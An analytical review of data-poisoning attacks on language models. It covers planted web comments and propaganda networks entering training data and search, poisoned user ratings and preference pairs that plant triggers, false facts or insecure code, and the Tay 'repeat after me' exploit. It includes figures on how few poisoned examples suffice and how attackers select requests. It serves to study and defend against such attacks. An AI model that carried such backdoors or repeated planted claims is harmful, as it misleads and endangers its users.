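The team found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl. They replaced those comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages, and 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Of these, 5.5% passed the filters that the Olmo 3 developers use. Together, these rates give an attacker a 0.13% chance per page of getting text into the training corpus, so the attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in.

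Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts, based on the same figures. The true number is probably higher, because Graf's team posted nothing on live sites, and many sites block automated accounts or have moderators who delete spam. Even so, one person with suitable software could make enough attempts, which suggests that the crawl and the filters alone are weak protection.

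Training pipelines do filter out some kinds of content. Common Crawl doesn't capture advertisements because it saves each page before they load. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the poison from unnatural passages, such as those that teach a model to produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims kept their meaning. The documents that worked reliably in the experiment with 72 models might therefore be less effective after rewriting than ordinary-looking propaganda.

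### A voter guide written for chatbots

Getting into a chatbot's answers through web search is much easier. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Ben Torres Ezrick, who had held senior jobs at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, built a voter guide called the Ballot Brief. He used AI agents to gather information on thousands of candidates, and hoped both people and chatbots would read the site. In a Washington Post report, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) found that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

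The reporters and a data firm, Promptwatch, asked chatbots from six companies for a guide to every race at one address in each of about 3,100 US counties, including the candidates' views on the main issues. The percentages therefore cover only this one request, which a site like Ezrick's fits unusually well. Other election questions might have produced far fewer citations. A citation also doesn't show how much of the answer came from the cited page.

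*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) traced a few chatbot errors to specific web pages. The Ballot Brief credited an Ohio senator with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake. Another site had put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated that too. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him, and he corrected the page.

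Ezrick told the reporters that he strives for accuracy and doesn't want to be voters' only source, and he changed how the site works after they showed him its errors. By his own count, Microsoft's systems had referred to the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. OpenAI said it improves its models' responses when someone points out a problem. In a second round of tests, after the reporters had shared their findings with OpenAI, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in only 4% of answers. Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, had relied on established non-profit guides in the first round but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second, and Anthropic did not explain the change.

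Shifts this fast are to be expected with search, because the operator can end a site's influence by blocking it or ranking it lower, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI didn't say what it had done, and another change may have contributed to the fall. Ballotpedia, a long-established guide with about 90 staff, had been blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings, and it lifted the block at about the same time. Until then, ChatGPT couldn't access the better-known site and had fewer good pages to choose from.

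The size of the web offers little protection against planted content, because a page competes only with other pages that answer the same question, and a chatbot reads only a few of them. One person with one site can reach a large part of the audience for that question, at least until a better page appears or the operator intervenes. By then, a crawler may have copied the page, and the copy can enter a later training corpus even after the search system has dropped the site.

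### The Pravda network and data voids

The Pravda network is a much larger and more deliberate effort. Its websites spread pro-Kremlin material in many languages, mostly by republishing and machine-translating it. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open language model, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) brought the network to wide attention in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They work for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's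 *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Sadeghi and Blachez also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, disputed the figure and the explanation. The researchers objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions or its scoring rules, that the questions were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and that the audit grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

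They ran their own test on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. They asked each chatbot 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support disinformation. Most of the others warned readers in some way, but about a third of them presented the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports, which gives it more standing than it deserves.

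The citations came from narrow questions. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of them, and the other 20 came from questions the team modelled on very specific Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the citations resulted from data voids, topics on which reputable sources have written little or nothing. They argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

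The evidence for data voids is good, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Someone who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to write about things that nobody else covers, and the team concedes that people can create voids artificially. A false story about an invented event starts out with no honest coverage, because reporters haven't heard of it. Still, millions of articles seem to have little effect on questions that reputable outlets cover well, although a handful may be enough on a question that those outlets ignore.

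The two percentages also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Ten of Alyukov's 13 questions were narrow, so even 5% may be too high for ordinary use. Nobody outside the companies knows how often real users ask questions like these. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time. That figure includes failures to respond, so it isn't directly comparable with the 33% from March.

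A newer test addresses some of the complaints about method. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard and published its scoring rules. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put the questions to six chatbots with web access and got 180 answers. An answer passed only if it rejected the false claim at the start, analysed the evidence correctly and reached the right conclusion.

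The chatbots passed about three-quarters of the time. They also failed completely less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted an answer as a complete failure if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search as one if the first page of results offered only the false version. The AI summaries above search results failed completely more often than the search engines. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, but Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

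Two other findings fit the idea of data voids. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, also told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools made more errors where doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The false stories were so recent that they probably reached the chatbots through search. The companies could respond just as quickly. After NPR shared its results with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for the failed questions.

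### Whether a campaign has changed a model's weights

To look for influence on the weights, researchers have to examine training data or test a model without web search. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, did both. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is 160 times the 250 documents that planted a backdoor, but the backdoor used an invented trigger, whereas news organisations everywhere publish daily about the war in Ukraine. The comparison is more worrying for obscure claims that only Pravda sites discuss.

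The lab could not find out whether these pages had affected a model. It tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta without chat training. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed, so the lab used older propaganda. It gave the model the first sentence of an article and let it continue.

The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did the same with a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. But DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

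These results show that state propaganda has reached the weights of at least one large model, but not that it changed what the model tells people. A model can memorise an article and still describe its claims as false when someone asks about them. The failure with Reliable Russian News is also only weak evidence that the model didn't learn from it, since a model can learn from text it can't recite. Sometimes a site's design accidentally keeps its articles out of training data. A group of sites that distribute Chinese state media used JavaScript to load their articles, but Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages.

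In earlier experiments, further training on corrective examples greatly weakened the known backdoors. DFRLab therefore overstates the difference between search and training when it argues that an operator can block a site in search but can fix poisoned weights only by fully retraining the model. The developer has to discover the problem first, though, and has no citation to trace when the influence comes through the weights.

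Filtering data before training takes less work than correcting a model afterward. *TildeOpen LLM* describes filtering out Russian state propaganda and treating Russian-language text with particular care, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects. Removing known propaganda sites still leaves copies elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that link to Pravda sites. Those articles could carry the network's claims into training data from a far more trusted source.

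The best evidence that outside text has shifted models' opinions comes from governments' ordinary control of the media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese-language training text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of an open dataset, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, up to 24% had such passages. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would have missed most of them.

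The team then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, further on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, when the team asked in Chinese, the model's answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text shifted its answers in the same direction, but less. The 6,400 articles are not a threshold comparable to the 250 documents, because the team trained the model on the articles alone, and the model had seen little Chinese before.

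Commercial models, whose training data are secret, completed distinctive phrases from the state's articles between 3% and almost 10% of the time, and they gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its national language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues say that each result has other possible explanations, but that state control of the media best explains all of them together. They think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional.

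There is fairly strong evidence that a state can affect a shared model's weights by dominating what people publish in a language. There is no comparable evidence that a deliberate campaign can do this, and none that a single person or a small organisation can. A small group would have better chances in a language with little text online, where each page makes up more of the total. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million articles, found that state media account for as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Graf and colleagues warn that planted comments could saturate a small language more easily than English.

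## Ratings from one user and from dishonest raters

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer goes straight to the developer, whereas text planted on the web has to be collected by a crawler and pass several filters. But rating an answer gives a user less control than writing a web page, because the user can only approve or reject what the model has already written. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could still plant a false fact in a shared model by rating its answers.

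### An answer the model gives half the time

The attacker in the study uses a chatbot whose developer trains it further on users' ratings. They choose what to ask and how to rate the reply, but the model writes every reply. To plant a false statement, they have to get the model to produce it, and then they have to approve that reply. The attack works only if the approval changes what the model tells other people who ask ordinary questions.

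Hillel's team ran most of its tests with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method from *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a comparison between two answers to the same request, but KTO can learn from a single answer rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, and KTO did at least as well as DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

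Training lowers a number called the loss. For an answer with a thumbs-up, the KTO loss is

$$L = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(r - z_0)\big), \qquad r = \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the answer's probability before this round of training and $p_{\text{new}}$ is its probability now. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted overall, and $\beta$ sets how soon the loss levels off. The loss falls as an approved answer becomes more probable. For a thumbs-down, the sign inside the brackets changes, so the loss falls as the answer becomes less probable. Once an answer's probability has moved a long way in either direction, further ratings of it have almost no effect.

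The effect of a rating also depends on how often the model already gives the rated answer. Suppose the model has two possible answers and gives the false one with probability $p$. A thumbs-up on the false answer moves the model in proportion to $1-p$, but the attacker can give one in only a fraction $p$ of attempts. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. It is about 25 times smaller when $p$ is 1%, because the attacker rarely sees the false answer, and equally small when $p$ is 99%, because each thumbs-up barely changes the model.

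The attacker therefore writes requests for which the model is about equally likely to give a true or a false answer. Hillel and colleagues found that this step works on both small and large models. The false answer appeared in 47% of replies from Qwen 2.5-7B, 68% from Zephyr-7B and 43% from GPT-5, a much stronger commercial model.

### Two hundred ratings among two thousand

For the main experiments, the team trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public preference dataset. One set of poisoned ratings promoted an animal that does not exist. Before training, the model chose the false statement about the animal in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's requests had also contained the question that other users might ask. Random guessing would give 50%, so the weaker attack stopped the model from rejecting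 the statement but did not make the model favour it. The model's scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

False financial news was easier to plant. The untrained model already chose the false headlines 34% of the time, which Hillel and colleagues attribute to small models' tendency to make up answers to vague financial questions. With 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000, the figure rose to 81%. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 honest ones, it was still 73%. The team concluded that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, as Souly and colleagues had found for poisoned documents. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the poisoned ratings all push the model the same way, while honest ratings on other subjects push it in unrelated directions that don't cancel the effect.

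That explanation holds only while nobody else rates answers to the same question. Ethayarajh and colleagues analysed what happens when raters contradict each other. If a share $s$ of them prefer answer A to answer B, DPO training that runs to its optimum multiplies the model's original odds of giving A instead of B by

$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The number of raters does not appear in the formula. With the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, attackers who make up 60% of the raters multiply the odds of their answer by 58. If the model used to give the honest answer 100 times as often as theirs, it will still give the honest answer more often. At 75% the factor is about 59,000, and few honest answers would remain more likely than the attackers' answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard it as a flaw that DPO can leave a model favoring the minority's answer, but here the minority is honest,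 so the flaw protects other users.

### False facts that did not reach open-ended answers

People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When Hillel's team asked open questions instead, the false facts mostly did not appear. They tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 ratings, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned. Even with 2,000 of 5,000 ratings poisoned, the model went back to its earlier answers about both the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers.

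The team thinks more poisoned ratings would eventually close the gap. The 16% result gives this some support, but that run raised both the number of poisoned ratings and their share, so it's unclear which mattered.

In another experiment in the paper, the team used direct access to the training data to pair ordinary questions with false answers. With 200 such examples among 2,000, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open questions, so preference training can change what a model states as fact. The unprivileged attacker probably faced a different obstacle, which is that the model learned the false answer in reply to a contrived request and did not repeat it reliably when asked the plain question.

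Insecure code was the exception. The attacker rewarded programs that skipped a security check when connecting to an online service. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were poisoned, the flaw appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions and in 53% of two-option questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that conflicts with its earlier training. A coding flaw is also more likely to go unnoticed than a false headline, since the program still works.

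The attack was much weaker when the team replaced KTO with DPO and kept the same data. The false statement about the animal appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones, though the paper doesn't make clear whether 11% is the new rate or the increase. Either way, 11% is far below 51% or 65%, although Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO. DPO would also be harder to exploit for an attacker with only a thumbs-up button, because someone has to pair two answers to the same request.

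### From a 7B model to a commercial chatbot

The study involved no real users. The team generated the requests and answers by computer and assigned the ratings automatically, to imitate the records a real attacker would leave. They used GPT-5 only to test whether a model would produce the false answer, and did not train it on the ratings.

The training settings probably helped the attack too. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate of 0.000005 for KTO, even when a developer trains only a small set of added weights, as Hillel's team did. Hillel's multiple-choice tests used 0.0001, 20 times as high. In Souly's fine-tuning tests, a higher learning rate greatly reduced the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed. For open-ended tests, Hillel's team lowered the rate to 0.00002 and went through the data three times, because the model might otherwise have broken down. The gap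 between the multiple-choice and open-ended results may therefore come partly from the training as well as the form of the question.

A commercial developer may also use ratings less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained a model to predict which answers would get a thumbs-up from users. They found its predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often didn't click the button when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, and tended to click it during the pleasantries at the end of a conversation. The developers now use the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. A dishonest click could still affect such a system, but less directly than in Hillel's experiments.

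Other choices could make each click count for more. KTO lets a developer correct for an imbalance between good and bad ratings by giving the rarer kind more weight. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, Ethayarajh and colleagues would give each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down. An attacker who uses the rarer button would get the same extra weight.

Experiments on 7B models can show that a rating given in an artificial context sometimes changes answers elsewhere, and that unrelated honest ratings don't necessarily prevent this. We can't infer from these experiments how many ratings it would take to change ChatGPT or Claude, because that depends on filtering, weighting and training settings that the companies keep secret, and on whether larger models are better at distinguishing a contrived request from an ordinary question.

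### Paid raters and the reward model

Paid raters have more influence than ordinary users, and researchers studied them first. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a hypothetical attack by a rater whose job is to write harmful requests and mark the safer of two answers. The rater adds a secret trigger to some requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack succeeds, anyone who knows the trigger can get the finished model to comply with almost any harmful request.

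Rando and Tramèr simulated this with a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. Altering 212 of them, or 0.5%, was enough to corrupt a 7B reward model. The model still identified the safer answer about three-quarters of the time on requests without the trigger, but with the trigger its accuracy fell from 73% to 42%, so it scored the more harmful answer higher more often than not.

Changing the final model took ten times as many poisoned comparisons as corrupting the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters against the corrupted reward models, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. The backdoor appeared in the chat models only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. For a narrower backdoor, limited to requests about murder, 3% was enough.

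The two stages differ because the attacker can no longer choose what gets a rating. Rewarding harmful answers has no effect if the main model never writes any during reinforcement learning. Hillel's attacker faces the same problem when $p$ is close to zero. More poisoned comparisons help the attacker by making the reward model more confident and putting the trigger into more of the requests.

When Rando and Tramèr ran the reinforcement learning twice over data with 3% poison, the backdoor appeared but was weaker than after one run with 5%. They took this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned requests the model sees. But a second pass repeats the same requests instead of adding new ones. Every run also used the same dataset, so 5% always meant the same number of comparisons. Their attack also assumes that the developer uses the same requests for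 the reward model and for reinforcement learning, and that nobody checks the ratings.

### Contributors who write the answers

An attacker who can write whole examples doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the answer they want. Wan and colleagues had already shown this for instruction fine-tuning without ratings. They trained models of up to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, and added 100 poisoned examples that labelled hostile texts about James Bond as favourable. The model then classified 92.8% of hostile texts about Bond as favourable, across 13 tasks that were not in its training data.

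When the attacker could use only correctly labeled examples, 100 of them still produced an error rate of 55.6%, and 400 produced 77.6%. Spreading the poisoned examples over many tasks also helped the attacker. In a harder attack, meant to degrade the model's output on any task, 756 poisoned examples had almost no effect when confined to two training tasks but caused large losses on new tasks when spread over 36.

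Wan and colleagues tried two defences. They dropped the 6.3% of training examples that a partly trained model found hardest to predict, which removed half of the poisoned examples and cut the error rate to 35.2%. Stopping training after two passes through the data instead of ten cut the error rate to 21.4%, because the model learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the ordinary ones. Both defences made the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary tasks.

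In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to preference data. Their attacker wants a chatbot to speak well or badly of a company, such as Coca-Cola or Shell, or of a group, such as refugees. The attack uses no secret trigger, so it would affect all users. The attacker adds comparisons in which the preferred answer mentions the target in the desired tone. The developer also fine-tunes the chatbot on the preferred answers.

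The team added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to one dataset of 44,000 (4.6%) and 3,500 to another of 349,000 (1%). Averaged across the targets, the resulting reward models ranked the planted answers above the original favourites in 80% to 95% of cases. The team then had the main model write 32 answers to each request and trained it on the one the reward model ranked highest. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset met the team's criteria for success, meaning that the desired mentions had become more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of answers. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the finished model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, including answers to unrelated questions, which any developer would notice.

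These results don't establish that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned comparisons regardless of dataset size. The larger dataset had eight times as many comparisons, and the attack on it used less than twice as many poisoned ones, but the attacker also had much less to change. Even without poisoning, a reward model trained on the larger dataset ranked the planted, machine-written answers above the human favourites 65% of the time, against 22% for the smaller one. The team also didn't look for the smallest number of poisoned comparisons that would work.

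The attack relied on poisoning two stages of training. It succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model already mentioned the target in the desired tone in more than 5.3% of its answers. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used an unpoisoned reward model to choose among the same answers, it selected few of the planted ones until they made up the majority. The researchers therefore recommend that developers get fine-tuning data and reward-model data from different sources.

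### Preference pairs without a reward model

DPO trains a model directly on comparisons, so poisoned ones don't have to pass through a separate reward model. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated the backdoor attack with DPO on three 7B models, using the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr. They needed to reverse 4–5% of the comparisons when they chose them at random, but reversing 0.5%, or about 212, had a similar effect when they chose them carefully.

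The attack reversed the preference labels on the pairs where an unpoisoned copy of the model was most confident, because DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model. But finding these pairs requires access to the model, and the most effective pairs differ between models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of them, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either.

The 0.5% figure also depends on how the team measured harm and how long it trained the models. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers at 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 for a model with 5% random poison. After two passes, the poisoned Llama 2 model scored lower, at 2.09 against 2.93. On the team's other measure, which was based on a reward model, the 5% random attack was stronger throughout.

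Without the trigger, the attacker had to reverse far more comparisons. Making a model harmful in general took 25% of them if the attacker chose the most effective ones, and about 50% if they chose at random. This is close to what one would expect from a vote, since honest raters have judged the same kinds of request and the reversed comparisons have to outweigh theirs.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly with DPO. In one attack, the researchers poisoned 3% of the comparisons so that the model would mention a brand or a political subject when a trigger appeared. The rate of extra mentions, averaged over four subjects, ranged from under 1% for Yi-1.5-9B to 82% for Qwen-1.5-14B. Results for a single model could vary just as widely between subjects. Llama-2-7B mentioned Trump in 96% of triggered answers but Tesla in only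 4%. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

The choice of trigger could matter more than the choice of model. With the same share of poisoned data, Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla about 6% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary short question and 97% of the time when it was an odd word unrelated to the conversation. This fits the idea that honest data weaken the effect of a common phrase but not that of an invented trigger.

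Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poison from 0.01% to 5%. For Llama-3-8B, Tesla and the ordinary trigger, the frequency of mentions $f$ roughly followed

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $r$ is the poisoned share as a fraction. The team takes this to mean that even a small amount of poison can change a model dramatically, but the formula suggests nearly the opposite. It gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.25% at a share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Each extra percentage point multiplies the frequency by about four, while the first tenth of a point raises it by only about 15%. An attacker with a very small share would achieve almost nothing in this setting. Because the size of the dataset stayed the same, the experiment does not show whether the same number of poisoned pairs would work in a larger one.

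In a second attack, Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of another dataset to make answers worse in some respect when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness fell sharply in almost every model, but honesty changed little. They also tried replacing DPO with other training methods. rDPO, which is designed to handle wrong ratings, reduced the damage only slightly. IPO reduced it the most, but about three-quarters of the effect remained.

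A newer test suggests that a model can learn a poisoned preference without fully acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs rewarded a negative opinion of AI in answers to requests that touched on the subject. Both models learned to give the planted answers a higher probability than the alternatives. The attack also made such answers more common on new requests, but the success rates there suggest that the preference carried over only partly. Hillel's team saw a similar gap between choosing a false statement and writing one, so measuring only which of two answers a model picks may well overstate an attack's effect.

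### Poison at two stages

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during fine-tuning survives later preference training, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They poisoned 90 of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with such requests more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present. Clean preference training afterwards, with either DPO or PPO, reduced that rate to nearly zero.

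The backdoor was still in the model but inactive. When the team poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and up to 1% of the comparisons for DPO, the success rate approached 100% in the 1.7B model. With poisoned comparisons alone, the attack needed 2% of them to reach that rate. The difference was larger for PPO, where poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had no meaningful effect by itself but worked if the attacker had also poisoned the fine-tuning data. This is probably because the fine-tuning poison makes the model produce some harmful answers, which the corrupted reward model can then reinforce.

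This casts some doubt on the 5% figure from 2023. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also included their poisoned comparisons in the fine-tuning data, and they stated that the attack works without this step. It did not work without it in Sanderson's experiments, at least at 5% and with newer models. The figure may therefore apply only to an attacker who can influence both the fine-tuning data and the ratings, and someone who can influence only the ratings may need to poison a larger share.

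Other recent work studies how to do the same damage by reversing fewer ratings. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), the attacker can only reverse existing ratings. The paper's method takes a poisoned dataset and searches for another that would produce the same reward function with fewer reversals. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that such an attacker has trouble predicting the result, because each rating is a choice between two answers and affects the final model only indirectly.

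### The access each attacker needs

The percentages in these studies are hard to compare because the attackers can do very different things.

| Study | Request | Answers | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | attacker writes it | model writes them | an ordinary account |
| Rando and Tramèr | attacker writes it | model writes them | a job as a rater |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | attacker adds a trigger | attacker leaves them unchanged | the ratings and, for the 0.5% result, the model |
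| Fu and colleagues | attacker adds a trigger | attacker rewrites one or swaps the two | the preference dataset |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | attacker copies an existing one | attacker writes one or both | data for fine-tuning and for the reward model |
| Wan and colleagues | attacker writes it | attacker writes them | the fine-tuning dataset |
| Sanderson and colleagues | attacker adds a trigger | attacker writes them in fine-tuning, swaps them later | both datasets |

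Researchers usually assume this access without showing that anyone could get it. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies similar attacks on image generators, is unusual in stating that access to the raters is a premise of its threat model, "not a verifiable fact". The assumption is most plausible for public datasets, which anyone can copy, alter and republish, and for small teams of raters. If the 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT had shared the rankings equally, each would have supplied 2.5% of them. By Rando and Tramèr's figures, one dishonest contractor could have corrupted the reward model, and two could have reached the 5% that changed their final model, provided that nobody compared the contractors' ratings.

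Whether an attack requires a fixed number of ratings or a fixed share of them matters much more when the feedback comes from the public. If a company trains on a million ratings, 5% is 50,000, which would take many accounts or an automated program. One person could submit a hundred ratings, the number in Hillel's false-news test, in an afternoon. But Hillel's team never mixed them with more than 10,000 honest ratings, and no published experiment seems to have tested a hundred among a million.

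## Deployed chatbots that changed with user feedback

Outsiders have no access to a commercial chatbot's training, so they can't run experiments like Hillel's on it. But they can study products that misbehaved after release because of what users typed or clicked. In 2016, an online crowd got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. In 2025, ordinary users' ratings contributed to ChatGPT flattering people, although nobody had planned this.

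### Tay and the words "repeat after me"

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging services. Tay wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American, and Microsoft told people it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), the engineers had trained Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and expected it to learn more language from its conversations.

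The most detailed timeline comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science. Thomas read threads on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. The first thread about Tay began at 11:00. For almost six hours, people baited Tay more or less at random. They got some laughs but, in Thomas's view, did not corrupt it. At about 16:50, a Twitter user found that Tay would copy any text if told to "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan.

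IEEE Spectrum also describes a 4chan post that linked to Tay's account and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. The group was only loosely coordinated, made up of strangers who shared a target and a method. Tay tweeted more than 95,000 times within 16 hours of its launch. It posted a goodnight message just after midnight, and later that morning Microsoft was deleting many of the worst tweets.

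### How much Tay learned

Davi Ottenheimer analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets for flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) and found that Twitter users had dictated almost all the offensive ones. The users then took screenshots that showed only Tay's reply, so that it seemed to have come up with the words itself. Ottenheimer therefore disputed the widespread news reports that users had taught Tay to be racist. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) also attributed many of the nastiest tweets to copying.

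Thomas at first assumed that Tay absorbed the dictated text and reused it with other people. He withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none. He had no access to Tay's code, but he suspected that "repeat after me" was a fixed rule left over from development, because an old open-source chatbot called ALICE had a similar one.

Others think that Tay did learn from the attack. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of AI attacks that draws on data from the US non-profit MITRE, describes Tay as having absorbed the abusive language and repeated it unprompted to innocent users. In the usual example, someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody had dictated this reply, but Thomas thought it looked like an ordinary mistake by a program that assembles sentences from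 a large body of text, which Tay could have made without any help from 4chan.

The Verge found other unprompted remarks that contradicted each other. Within 15 hours, Tay had called feminism a "cancer" and also said it loved feminism. If the crowd had changed Tay's language much, the remarks would probably have been more consistently hostile. Different answers to the same question before and after the attack would be better evidence of a change, but nobody seems to have published any.

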